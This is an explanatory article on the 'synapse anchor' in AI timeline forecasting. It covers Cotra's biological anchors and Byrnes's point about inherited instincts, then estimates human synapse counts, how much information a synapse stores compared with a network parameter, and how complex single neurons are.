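# The synapse anchor: estimating AI model size from the human brain, and what it leaves out about inherited instincts

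## What the synapse anchor is and how the dispute about instincts began

The synapse anchor is an assumption some AI forecasters make that a model with human-level ability will need about as many adjustable numbers as the human brain has connections between nerve cells, roughly 10^14 to 10^15 (a hundred trillion to a quadrillion). A forecaster who accepts this figure can then estimate how much computation the model would need to run and to train, and so roughly when somebody could afford to build it.

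One objection to the figure is that it leaves out heredity. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution built instincts and learning biases into the genome, and a count of the synapses in an adult brain does not measure that contribution. People still disagree about how much this omission matters, and the answer depends on some basic facts about brains and neural networks.

### Synapses and parameters

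A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses along a thin fibre. It influences other neurons through junctions called synapses, usually by releasing a chemical. Depending on the synapse, this makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a pulse of its own. The size of the effect is called the strength of the synapse. Experience can change this strength, and neuroscientists think such changes make up a large part of learning and memory.

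An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely modelled on this arrangement. Each of its units takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The network's parameters are these weights and a few other adjustable numbers.

Suppose unit C receives the number 2 from unit A and 1 from unit B. The connection from A has a weight of 0.5 and the connection from B has a weight of −0.25, so the total at C is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the right answer was 1, the total is 0.25 too low. A simple training rule multiplies one tenth of this error by the number that came through each connection and adds the result to that connection's weight. The weight from A rises to 0.55 and the weight from B rises to −0.225, so the same inputs now give 0.875, which is half as far from the right answer.

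The same example works with neurons in place of the units. Neuron A has a synapse that pushes neuron C towards firing, and neuron B has a synapse that holds C back. If experience slightly strengthens the synapse from A and weakens the one from B, the same pulses will bring C closer to firing than before. The circuit stores the effects of experience in the strengths of its two synapses, as the network does in its two parameters.

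Nobody has established that a brain corrects its synapses by anything like the rule above. *Parameter vs Synapse?*, a question on an online forum, describes a disagreement over whether the brain has a better method than backpropagation or a clumsy approximation of it. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for working out how each parameter in a large network should change.

Training repeats such corrections on a very large scale. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gives the example of a network that has to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. It starts in a random state. Its developers feed it a million labelled pictures, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the network's internal wiring to make a right answer more likely on similar pictures. Developers could instead program the computer with step-by-step instructions, which takes few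 resources when somebody can write them down, but instructions for telling dogs from cats are hard to write.

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, so the total at C in the example took three FLOP, two multiplications and an addition. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. An ordinary network uses every parameter each time it processes an input, so a network with more parameters takes more FLOP to run. Training takes far more, because the computer repeats the calculation and makes corrections for every example.

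The genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, inherited from its parents, and it guides the growth of the body, including the brain. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, less than many video files. An instinct is a behaviour or drive that appears without being learned, such as a newborn's sucking. "Inherited structure" is a broader term for everything about a brain's wiring, learning rules and drives that the genome fixes or biases before experience begins.

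### The argument for matching the counts

Written out in full, the synapse anchor is an argument from analogy:

1. The human brain is a working example of general intelligence.
2. What a brain has learned sits mostly in the strengths and the pattern of its synapses.
3. What a neural network has learned sits in its parameters.
4. A network that matches a human brain in ability should therefore have about as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

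The brain shows that a system with this many synapses can be intelligent, but a much smaller system might do as well. An artificial network keeps what it has learned in its parameters almost by definition, because training changes nothing else. It is less certain that the brain keeps what it has learned mostly in its synapses. Experience also changes neurons in other ways, such as how readily they fire, so the claim holds only if those changes store a minor part of what the brain learns.

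To get from there to equal counts, a forecaster has to assume how many parameters do the work of one synapse. One synapse might do the work of several parameters, or the reverse, and *Parameter vs Synapse?* calls neither implausible at first glance. Engineers might also use parameters less efficiently than evolution used synapses. According to Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast gave rise to the dispute about instincts, assumed that the model would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain in case digital networks turn out less efficient.

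The argument has another gap, which matters for instincts, because it goes from premises about what a brain has learned to a conclusion about what a brain can do. This step is valid only if learning accounts for nearly all of the ability. If much of human intelligence depends on drives, reflexes and learning rules that exist before any experience, then equal storage for learned content does not guarantee equal ability, because something else has to supply the part that isn't learned.

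### What forecasters want the number for

Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when she wrote the report that made this kind of estimate widely known. She announced it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). She asked for feedback and warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux". She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

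According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the report's central question is when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. The answer depends on how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and on how fast computation gets cheaper and budgets grow. Cotra concentrated on computation partly because many successful AI methods had existed for decades before researchers had enough computing power to make them competitive. Computation is also easy to measure, unlike data and algorithms.

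Forecasters can extrapolate prices and budgets from past trends. They had no past case for the amount of computation because nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra turned to the brain as a "proof of concept". A parameter count helps with this estimate because more parameters mean more computation each time the model runs and, in the scaling patterns Cotra relied on, more training data. A tenfold error in the count therefore affects the estimated training cost in both ways. On Karnofsky's account, training a model ten times the size of the brain on tasks in which each try takes days, weeks or months of thinking would have cost something like a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices.

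Cotra did not settle on one way of reading the brain's "training". She set out six, which she called biological anchors. Two units need explaining first. A subjective second is the time that a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second; for a language model it is the time it takes to get through three or four words, which is about what a person reads in a second. The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. With the weight that she gave to each, the anchors in Epoch AI's summary are:

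- Evolution anchor (10%): training takes as much computation as all animals' nervous systems performed since the first neurons.
- Lifetime anchor (5%): training takes about as much computation as one human brain performs while growing up.
- Neural network anchor, short horizon (15%): the model matches the brain's computing rate, has the number of parameters usual for networks at that rate, and gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes of experience.
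- Neural network anchor, medium horizon (30%): the same model, with feedback that takes from about a quarter of an hour to several days.
- Neural network anchor, long horizon (20%): the same model, with feedback that takes from days to decades.
- Genome anchor (10%): the model matches the brain's computing rate but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are far too low. The middle estimates range from about 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor to about 10^41 for the evolution anchor, or about ten trillion times as much.

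The synapse anchor is not on the list. The most similar entry is the neural network anchor, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters based on the brain's computing rate rather than its number of synapses. The two figures are close, and people who discuss the report often treat them as one idea, but they can be wrong for different reasons. A new count of synapses would change the synapse anchor and might not change Cotra's figure.

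Cotra's median forecast was around 2050, which now looks about twenty years too late according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The review attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods get more from each unit of computation. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, and later data suggested about 200%. The review finds less fault with the anchors. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. So the brain comparison is still worth getting right, even for someone who no longer accepts the original dates.

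### Byrnes's comment on the genome anchor

Steven Byrnes, who describes himself as a physicist by training and an AI safety researcher with a particular focus on brain algorithms, commented on the draft in 2020. He objected to the genome anchor, not to the use of synapses, and made his remark about instincts while making that objection.

Byrnes wrote that the genome anchor would make sense to him if people learned nothing during their lives. Everything an adult brain can do would then have to come from the genome, and a developer would have to search for a model complex enough to hold that much. But people do learn, so an adult brain contains a great deal that its genome never did. Byrnes then described the opposite position, in which the trained model corresponds to the synapses, and the genome corresponds to the network design and learning algorithm, which engineers choose before training.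 The number of parameters should then equal the number of synapses.

He did not wholly accept this either. He thought the truth was somewhere in between, but "a lot closer" to the synapse anchor, "that ignores instincts", than to the genome anchor, "that ignores learning". The remark was tentative. He apologized afterwards in case he had misunderstood, and he gave no figure for how far the truth might be from the synapse anchor. In a follow-up he developed the comparison further, matching one human lifetime with one training run.

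Byrnes remained interested in what a brain is born with. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he recalled the earlier comments as scepticism about the genome anchor, then made the case for taking the lifetime anchor more seriously. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his later picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience during the animal's life, and the other, which he calls the steering subsystem, is mostly inborn and supplies drives, reflexes and reward signals.

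A complete count of the brain's synapses includes those behind inborn reflexes, so saying that the count "ignores instincts" does not mean that it leaves some synapses out. It means that the count does not show how those synapses came to be set as they are. In a baby, they were set during growth guided by the genome, whereas a network that starts from random numbers has to get the equivalent settings from training or from its designers.

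This suggests that the objection is more about how much training a model needs than about how large it must be, and that inheritance could raise or lower the estimate. If evolution did a lot of work that training must now repeat, a forecast based on one lifetime of learning is too low. If a small genome sets much of the wiring by a few general rules, then many synapses hold little information, and a model might need fewer parameters. Some inherited structure may also be irrelevant, since a model that does scientific research doesn't need a sucking reflex, though it might well need some equivalent of curiosity.

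### The steps of the estimate

An estimate that takes the objection seriously goes through five steps:

1. Count the synapses in a human brain. The usual range is 10^14 to 10^15, and the low end, 10^14, gives a convenient reference value.
2. Convert synapses into parameters. At one parameter per synapse the reference value becomes 10^14 parameters; at ten per synapse it becomes 10^15.
3. Work out the computation: the FLOP/s that a model of that size needs to run, and then the total FLOP to train it, which depends on how much data it needs.
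4. Adjust for inheritance. This means finding out how much of the brain's wiring 7.5 × 10^8 bytes could specify and what animals and people actually have at birth, then deciding whether the correction belongs in the parameter count or in the training cost.
5. Check the result against animal brains and existing AI models, where researchers can compare size with ability directly.

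## Counting the synapses of a human brain

Nobody has counted the synapses of a human brain one by one. Most synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so telling them apart reliably takes an electron microscope. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that took five of these microscopes almost six months to image and produced more than two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

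Published synapse totals are estimated from samples. A researcher can multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, or multiply the number of synapses per cubic millimetre in a small piece of tissue by the total tissue volume. Most measurements come from the neocortex, the folded sheet of grey tissue that makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex.

### Neurons times synapses per neuron

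The usual estimate for the number of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion. To get it, researchers dissolve a piece of brain into a soup of loose cell nuclei and add an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of most neurons. As Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* explains, a fluorescent marker then makes those nuclei glow green. The researchers count the green nuclei in a few samples and scale up to the whole soup.

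*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) gives 16 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex and 69 billion for the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement. The rest of the brain has fewer than a billion. But the cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass, and the cerebellum only 10%.

The estimate of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it rests on the brains of four men, which can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the average. The two ranges barely touch, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), one of the technique's developers, answered the criticism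 in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The dispute matters less for a synapse count, because even 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of only 1.6.

The number of neurons in the cortex affects the result more, and it is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others.

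For synapses per neuron, the figure most people quote is 7,000. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, takes it from a 2005 article by the neurologist David Drachman, who paired it with 20 billion neurons in the neocortex:

20 billion × 7,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 synapses

Using 16 billion neurons instead of 20 billion lowers the answer to 1.1 × 10^14, but the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron may not fit the lower count. It appears to come from dividing an earlier estimate of all the synapses in the neocortex by 20 billion neurons. If so, a lower neuron count should raise the number of synapses per neuron, not lower the total. Multiplying 7,000 by 20 billion would also just recover the earlier estimate, so the neuron method would not be an independent check on the other method.

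Multiplying synapses per neuron by the number of neurons can give the wrong total if the average comes from only one part of the brain. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, traces a total of 7 × 10^14 synapses to Wikipedia, which in 2015 multiplied 7,000 synapses per neuron by 100 billion neurons. The 7,000 figure applies to the neocortex, but most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each, so the calculation gave tens of billions of cells a thousand times too many synapses.

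Another possible error is double counting, since each synapse connects two neurons. If "synapses per neuron" includes both the synapses through which a neuron receives signals and those through which it sends them, multiplying it by the number of neurons counts each synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves its product for this reason.

### Density times volume

The best measurements of the total number of synapses come from stereology, a set of methods for estimating what a solid object contains from thin slices of it. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) applied these methods to the brains of five young men.

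Researchers estimate the volume of the neocortex using a rule named after the mathematician Bonaventura Cavalieri. They cut the brain into parallel slabs, lay a grid of points over each cut face and count the points that land on neocortex. If each point represents one square centimetre, the slabs are 0.7 centimetres thick and 650 points land on neocortex, the volume is 650 × 0.7 = 455 cubic centimetres.

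Researchers measure the density with a procedure called the disector. They compare two very thin sections a known distance apart and count only the synapses that appear in one and not in the other. Large synapses show up in more sections than small ones, so counting every synapse visible in each section would inflate the total. The 2001 study sampled each of the four main regions of the neocortex separately, because density might differ between them.

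Its average was 164 trillion synapses, or 1.64 × 10^14, and the five brains typically differed from that by about 17%. The 455 cubic centimetres in the example is a realistic volume. BioNumbers' *Neuronal density in the neocortex* gives 44 million neurons per cubic centimetre of human neocortex, and 20 billion neurons at that density would fill about 455 cubic centimetres. Dividing the synapses by this volume gives roughly 360 million per cubic millimetre:

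360 million per mm³ × 455,000 mm³ ≈ 1.64 × 10^14 synapses

The total depends heavily on the density used. Drachman's article gives about a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre of cortex (a billion per cubic millimetre). At 455 cubic centimetres, that would make 4.5 × 10^14 synapses, three times the total he gives in the same sentence. The paper *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* also gives a billion per cubic millimetre, but for mouse cortex. On these numbers, mouse cortex is almost three times as dense as human cortex, so a human total calculated from mouse tissue would be far too high.

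Using the wrong volume can also distort the estimate. AI Impacts cites an anatomical figure of 1,006 cubic centimetres for the human neocortex, more than twice the volume above. That figure includes the white matter underneath, which is mostly long fibres and has few synapses. Both this volume and the density of a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre appear in respectable sources, but multiplying them counts the white matter as if it were full of synapses and gives about 10^15, the top of the usual range.

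Some of the space even within grey matter has no synapses. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* measured how much of the human temporal cortex different components occupy. Most of it was neuropil, the tangle of fine branches where synapses form, but cell bodies and blood vessels took up some of the rest. A density measured only in neuropil is therefore too high for the whole cortex and has to be reduced first.

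Electron-microscope reconstructions show every neuron and synapse in a small block of tissue, including which neurons each synapse joins, whereas stereology gives only the number of synapses. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* uses two of the best-known reconstructions. One covers about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, and the other covers a fragment of the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old patient with drug-resistant epilepsy.

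*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that the human reconstructions cover about one-millionth of a brain. That is a small sample for estimating a total, especially when the tissue comes from one region of one patient. The 2001 count is much older, but it sampled all the main regions of five brains, so it remains the better source for the total. The reconstructions are more useful for learning how synapses connect particular cells.

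### Why published totals differ by a factor of ten

Direct estimates of the number of synapses in the cortex fall within a fairly narrow range. AI Impacts quotes two textbooks, one giving 0.6 × 10^14 synapses and 10 billion neurons, the other 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and 20 billion neurons. The fourfold gap comes from a twofold difference in the number of neurons and a twofold difference in the number of synapses per neuron.

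Higher totals often have weaker support. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* gives a total of 3.6 × 10^14, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but according to the entry, the 29,800 does not appear in the original source. Wikipedia's figure of 7 × 10^14 came from applying a neocortical average to the whole brain. The same Wikipedia article gave 10^15 for a three-year-old child and between 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 for an adult, so a quoted range of "10^14 to 10^15" may combine two ages as well as several methods.

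### Which synapses to include

Some of the variation would remain even if everybody counted perfectly, because a forecaster has to decide what the count should cover.

**The neocortex or the whole brain.** The neocortex has a large part in language, planning and reasoning, the abilities forecasters mostly care about. But it doesn't work alone, and some of the other regions may supply much of what is inborn. AI Impacts scales up from the neocortex to the whole brain in two ways. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, which suggests multiplying by about 1.3, and uses about 44% of the brain's energy, which suggests multiplying by 2.3. Starting from 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, this gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain.

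The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the neuron counts. There are only about 0.7 billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, and they would need around 250,000 synapses each to make up the difference. Typical neurons have between 1,000 and 10,000. At 10,000 each, those regions would add just 0.07 × 10^14. The antibody misses some kinds of neuron, so 0.7 billion may be too low, but even at 10,000 synapses per neuron, the true count would have to be about 25 times higher to reach the upper figure.

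*Small but Mighty*, an article on misconceptions about the cerebellum, argues that it contributes more to human thought than it is given credit for. The cerebellum has more than half of the brain's neurons, and its outer parts expanded during evolution along with the regions of cortex that combine information from different senses. But neuron counts alone are a poor guide to a brain's capacity for thought. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum.

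The decision makes little difference to the synapse count. At five synapses each, 69 billion granule cells account for about 0.3 trillion. The cerebellum also has roughly 15 million Purkinje cells, large neurons with up to 200,000 synapses each, which add at most 3 trillion. Together, the two cell types add only about 2% of the neocortical total.

Young children have more densely packed synapses than adults, and the brain later prunes many of them. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* found that density at birth was in the adult range, peaked between the ages of one and two at about 50% above the adult average, and fell between two and sixteen. If the whole neocortex followed the same pattern at its adult size, the peak would be about 2.5 × 10^14 synapses. The real number is probably lower, because a toddler's cortex is smaller than an adult's. A 50% rise therefore doesn't support a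 childhood total of 10^15.

The adult count is the natural choice for a finished model, because an adult brain already has the abilities in question. The peak count may be better for estimating the cost of training, because a developer who removes parameters late in training has still paid to train them. Age matters less among adults. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) found that the number of neurons differed by less than 10% between the ages of 20 and 90.

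**Synapses or connected pairs.** In an artificial network, unit A usually has one weight for its connection to unit C. A real neuron A might connect to neuron C through three synapses, with strengths of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If C simply adds up their effects, a single weight of 0.5 is equivalent, and the forecaster should count the three synapses as one. Jain and Lichtman report that some pairs of neurons in human cortex have much stronger connections than researchers expected, so the issue isn't purely theoretical. But the three synapses may change separately and may sit on different branches of the neuron, where their effects do not simply add up, which is a reason to count each one.

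The table shows how each decision changes the total. It starts from the 2001 count of 1.64 × 10^14, except where it uses AI Impacts' range. The last row's average of two synapses per pair is an illustrative assumption.

| What the count covers | Total synapses |
|---|---|
| Adult neocortex, every synapse | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Adult neocortex and cerebellum | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| Whole adult brain, other regions at 10,000 synapses per neuron | 1.7 × 10^14 |
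| Whole adult brain, scaled up by AI Impacts | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 |
| Neocortex at the childhood peak | up to 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Adult neocortex, one per connected pair, at two synapses per pair | 0.8 × 10^14 |

### The reference value

The worked estimate uses 10^14 synapses as its reference value. On a logarithmic scale, every total in the table is closer to 10^14 than to 10^15, except the top of AI Impacts' range, which is almost exactly halfway between them. The figures near 10^15 depend on a misapplied average, a density that does not fit human cortex, or a claim about young children that the frontal-cortex measurements do not support. A more precise value, such as 1.7 × 10^14, would imply more accuracy than measurements from a handful of brains can give.

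The real adult total is probably one and a half to two times the rounded-down figure of 10^14, so a model based on that figure will look somewhat smaller and cheaper than one based on the best count. Anyone who prefers 1.7 × 10^14 can correct for this by multiplying the number of synapses by 1.7 before converting it into parameters.

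## How many parameters one synapse is worth

The simplest assumption is that one synapse is worth one parameter, but nobody has measured the ratio directly. A forecaster can test the assumption by comparing how much information a synapse and a parameter each store, or by finding how large an artificial network must be to do what a piece of nervous tissue does.

### How much a synapse's strength can store

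A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so n bits can distinguish 2^n options. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would store one bit in its strength, and a synapse with 16 possible strengths would store four. The number of bits depends on how precisely the brain can set and maintain a synapse's strength.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated this from anatomy. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the branches (dendrites) where a neuron receives its input. Bigger spines have stronger synapses. Sometimes the same incoming fibre forms synapses on two spines of the same dendrite. Both spines have received the same pulses and belong to the same cell, so if experience sets the strength, they should be the same size. Any difference between them shows how imprecise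 the process is.

Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region important for forming new memories. The block measured 6 × 6 × 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 287 complete spines. Together with tissue from two more rats, it yielded 17 usable pairs of spines that shared both a fibre and a dendrite. The two spines in a pair had nearly the same volume, with a typical scatter of 8.3% around their average. Spines that shared a fibre but sat on different dendrites matched no better than spines paired at random, which suggests that the pairs matched because of their shared history.

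The largest spines had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To count the distinguishable sizes in that range, Bartol and colleagues spaced them so that an ideal observer would tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With a scatter of 8.3%, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it:

log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes

If a synapse can take about 26 different sizes, it could store about 4.7 bits in its strength, because 2^4.7 is about 26. The choice of threshold changes this estimate little, since a threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

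Seventeen pairs from one brain region are a small sample, although the match was far too close to be chance, and another group found similar pairs in mouse cortex. The 4.7-bit figure also assumes that synapses use all 26 sizes equally often. If most spines are small and few are large, as in this block, the average synapse may hold less. A later analysis, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or about 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. For spine volumes in rat hippocampus, it found 2.7 to 2.8 bits and attributes the difference from 4.7 to a different method of estimating information. So 4.7 bits is at the top of the published range.

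### How much a parameter stores

A computer usually stores a parameter as a 16-bit or 32-bit number, but training uses only a small part of that space. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this part by training language models on random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict it by memorizing it.

Suppose a sequence contains 1,000 bits of information, and a computer with access to the trained model needs only 300 bits to reconstruct it. The model must be storing the other 700. Morris and colleagues added up this saving over the whole dataset, then repeated the measurement with larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits. The average over many models was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision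 of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits only raised capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other experiments give somewhat different values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up the literature as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times.

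The newest work suggests that all of these values may be too low. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that could memorize a list of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times. The width it needed, meaning the number of values it uses to represent each word, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so adding a fixed amount of width multiplied the number of facts that would fit.

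This evidence doesn't yet justify raising the figure of 3.6 bits. The networks were tiny, and the longest list had only 49,920 facts. The most striking result also leaves out the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for every word in the model's vocabulary. In these experiments the vocabulary grew with the list of facts, so the table grew too. In any case, a 16-bit parameter cannot store more than 16 bits.

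Taking 4.7 bits for the synapse and 3.6 for the parameter, the reference value of 10^14 synapses converts to:

10^14 × 4.7 / 3.6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 parameters

With the lowest estimate for the synapse, 1.9 bits, the answer is 0.5 × 10^14. On strength alone, then, one-to-one is about right.

This comparison probably overstates how many parameters a synapse is worth, because it measures the two differently. The figure for spines counts the sizes that someone with an electron microscope could tell apart, whether or not the brain uses the differences. The figure for parameters counts only information that training stored in a model and that was then retrieved from it. By the standard used for spines, a 16-bit parameter would count as nearly 16 bits, and a synapse would be worth about 0.3 parameters. That ratio is too low, because many of the tiny differences between 16-bit numbers don't change what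 a network does.

### Which cells a synapse joins

A synapse may also store information through which cells it connects. In a standard artificial network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Training doesn't change which units are connected, so a list of the weights in a fixed order describes the network completely. In a brain, almost all possible connections are missing. A description of its wiring has to include which cells each synapse joins as well as the synapse's strength, and the brain can store information by growing some connections and removing others.

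Picking one option out of N takes log2 N bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* applies this rule to the number of places where a new synapse could grow. The result depends on how many places there are, and people on AI forums have used very different numbers. Specifying which neuron a synapse comes from takes about 34 bits if it could be any of 20 billion in the cortex, but only 4 bits if it must be one of 16 nearby cells.

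The larger figure is too high even if every neuron could reach every other. Suppose a neuron has four possible partners and connects to two of them. Naming each partner separately takes 2 bits, or 4 bits in total, but picking one of the six possible pairs takes only 2.6 bits. The separate names take more bits because they also record the order in which the partners are listed, which makes no difference to the wiring. For a neuron with 7,000 synapses and 20 billion possible partners, leaving out the order lowers the address from 34 bits per synapse to about 23.

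Real neurons have far less choice, because a fibre can only form a synapse on a dendrite it passes. If a neuron connects to about one in seven of the cells within reach, the address takes about 4 bits per synapse. That proportion is only an illustration, but it shows that the lower forum estimate fits fairly ordinary wiring, while the higher one requires fibres that can go anywhere.

For the reference value, the three address figures give:

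- 4 address bits: 10^14 × (4.7 + 4) / 3.6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 parameters
- 23 address bits: 10^14 × (4.7 + 23) / 3.6 ≈ 7.7 × 10^14 parameters
- 34 address bits: 10^14 × (4.7 + 34) / 3.6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 parameters

The address could therefore raise the estimate about eightfold. This effect also depends on how many bits the forecaster assigns to a parameter. If the synapse's strength and the parameter each count as a full 16 bits, the estimate is (16 + 34) / 16, or about three parameters per synapse instead of eleven.

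There are reasons not to count all of the address as memory. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* notes that only an observer with direct access to every synapse could read out the full amount. A brain has to retrieve what it knows through the firing of its neurons, which recovers less. Much of the wiring may also be accidental. A randomly wired network takes as many bits to describe as a carefully arranged one, but the bits that describe random wiring are not knowledge.

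Connections also come and go. According to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*, up to 15% of spines in the sensory cortex of rodents turn over each day, and 5% in the motor cortex. If every spine were equally likely to disappear, half of those in the motor cortex would be gone within two weeks, yet animals remember things for much longer. *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* proposes that several synapses between the same two neurons jointly store a memory, so it survives when one of them disappears. If that is right, the lasting information is whether two neurons are strongly connected, and the exact location of each synapse adds little.

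### Imitating a single neuron

Synapses contribute to a neuron's computation as well as storing information. In the simple picture, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, like a unit in an artificial network. Real dendrites can combine inputs in more complicated ways, which a model might need extra parameters to reproduce.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020, published in *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to find out how complicated one neuron is. They fed random patterns of pulses into a detailed computer simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex. Then they trained artificial networks on the same input to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond.

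In an initial check, a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) almost perfectly imitated a textbook neuron that just adds up its inputs. The realistic cell was much harder to imitate. The network that worked had seven layers with 128 channels each, where a channel is roughly one artificial unit applied at every moment in time. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the network assigned the higher probability of firing to the correct one 99.1% of the time.

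The imitation is good but not perfect. The cell fired only about once a second, so nearly every millisecond had no pulse. At the setting Beniaguev and colleagues used, the network predicted a pulse in 0.2% of those empty milliseconds, or about two false alarms a second. Some of these may have been real pulses that it predicted a millisecond early or late.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that let in more current when the surrounding membrane is already active, so the effect of one synapse depends on its neighbours. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

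The result became well known as a number of artificial neurons, which ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the brain research centre where some of the team worked, puts at 600 to 900 for one real neuron. The number of parameters matters more for the synapse anchor, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives 9.2 million for the seven-layer network. The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, so the network used about 7,200 parameters per input. If every synapse needed that many, 10^14 synapses would need about 7 × 10^17 parameters.

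But the size of the network depends on the type of network as much as on the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound, since a much smaller network might do the same job. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a network. It has a small set of internal values that fade over time, somewhat as the voltage and chemical state of a neuron do, and it sums nearby inputs along virtual branches before combining them. On the same data, it passed the same accuracy threshold with 8,104 parameters, or about six per input, which lowered the estimate of the neuron's complexity by a factor of more than a thousand.

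*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* contains an example of the opposite effect. Its version of the imitation network had only four layers but 31 million parameters, mainly because it divided time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

Even six parameters per synapse may be too many, because not all of them have to be learned separately for each neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that in their picture, learning would change only the input layer of the network. The other layers describe how that kind of cell works, and every cell of the same kind could share them. Suppose that the brain has 1,000 kinds of neuron and that each takes 10 million parameters to describe. The shared descriptions would total 10^10 parameters, which is negligible next to 10^14. They would add more to the computation than to the parameter count, because a computer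 would have to work through the shared layers for each neuron every time the model ran.

This argument is weaker if dendrites learn too. Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that experience changes parts of neurons other than the synapses, though researchers still disagree about how much. Human neurons may also be more complicated than the rat cell in the simulation. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found that networks of every depth tested were worse at imitating a human cell than at imitating a similar rat cell.

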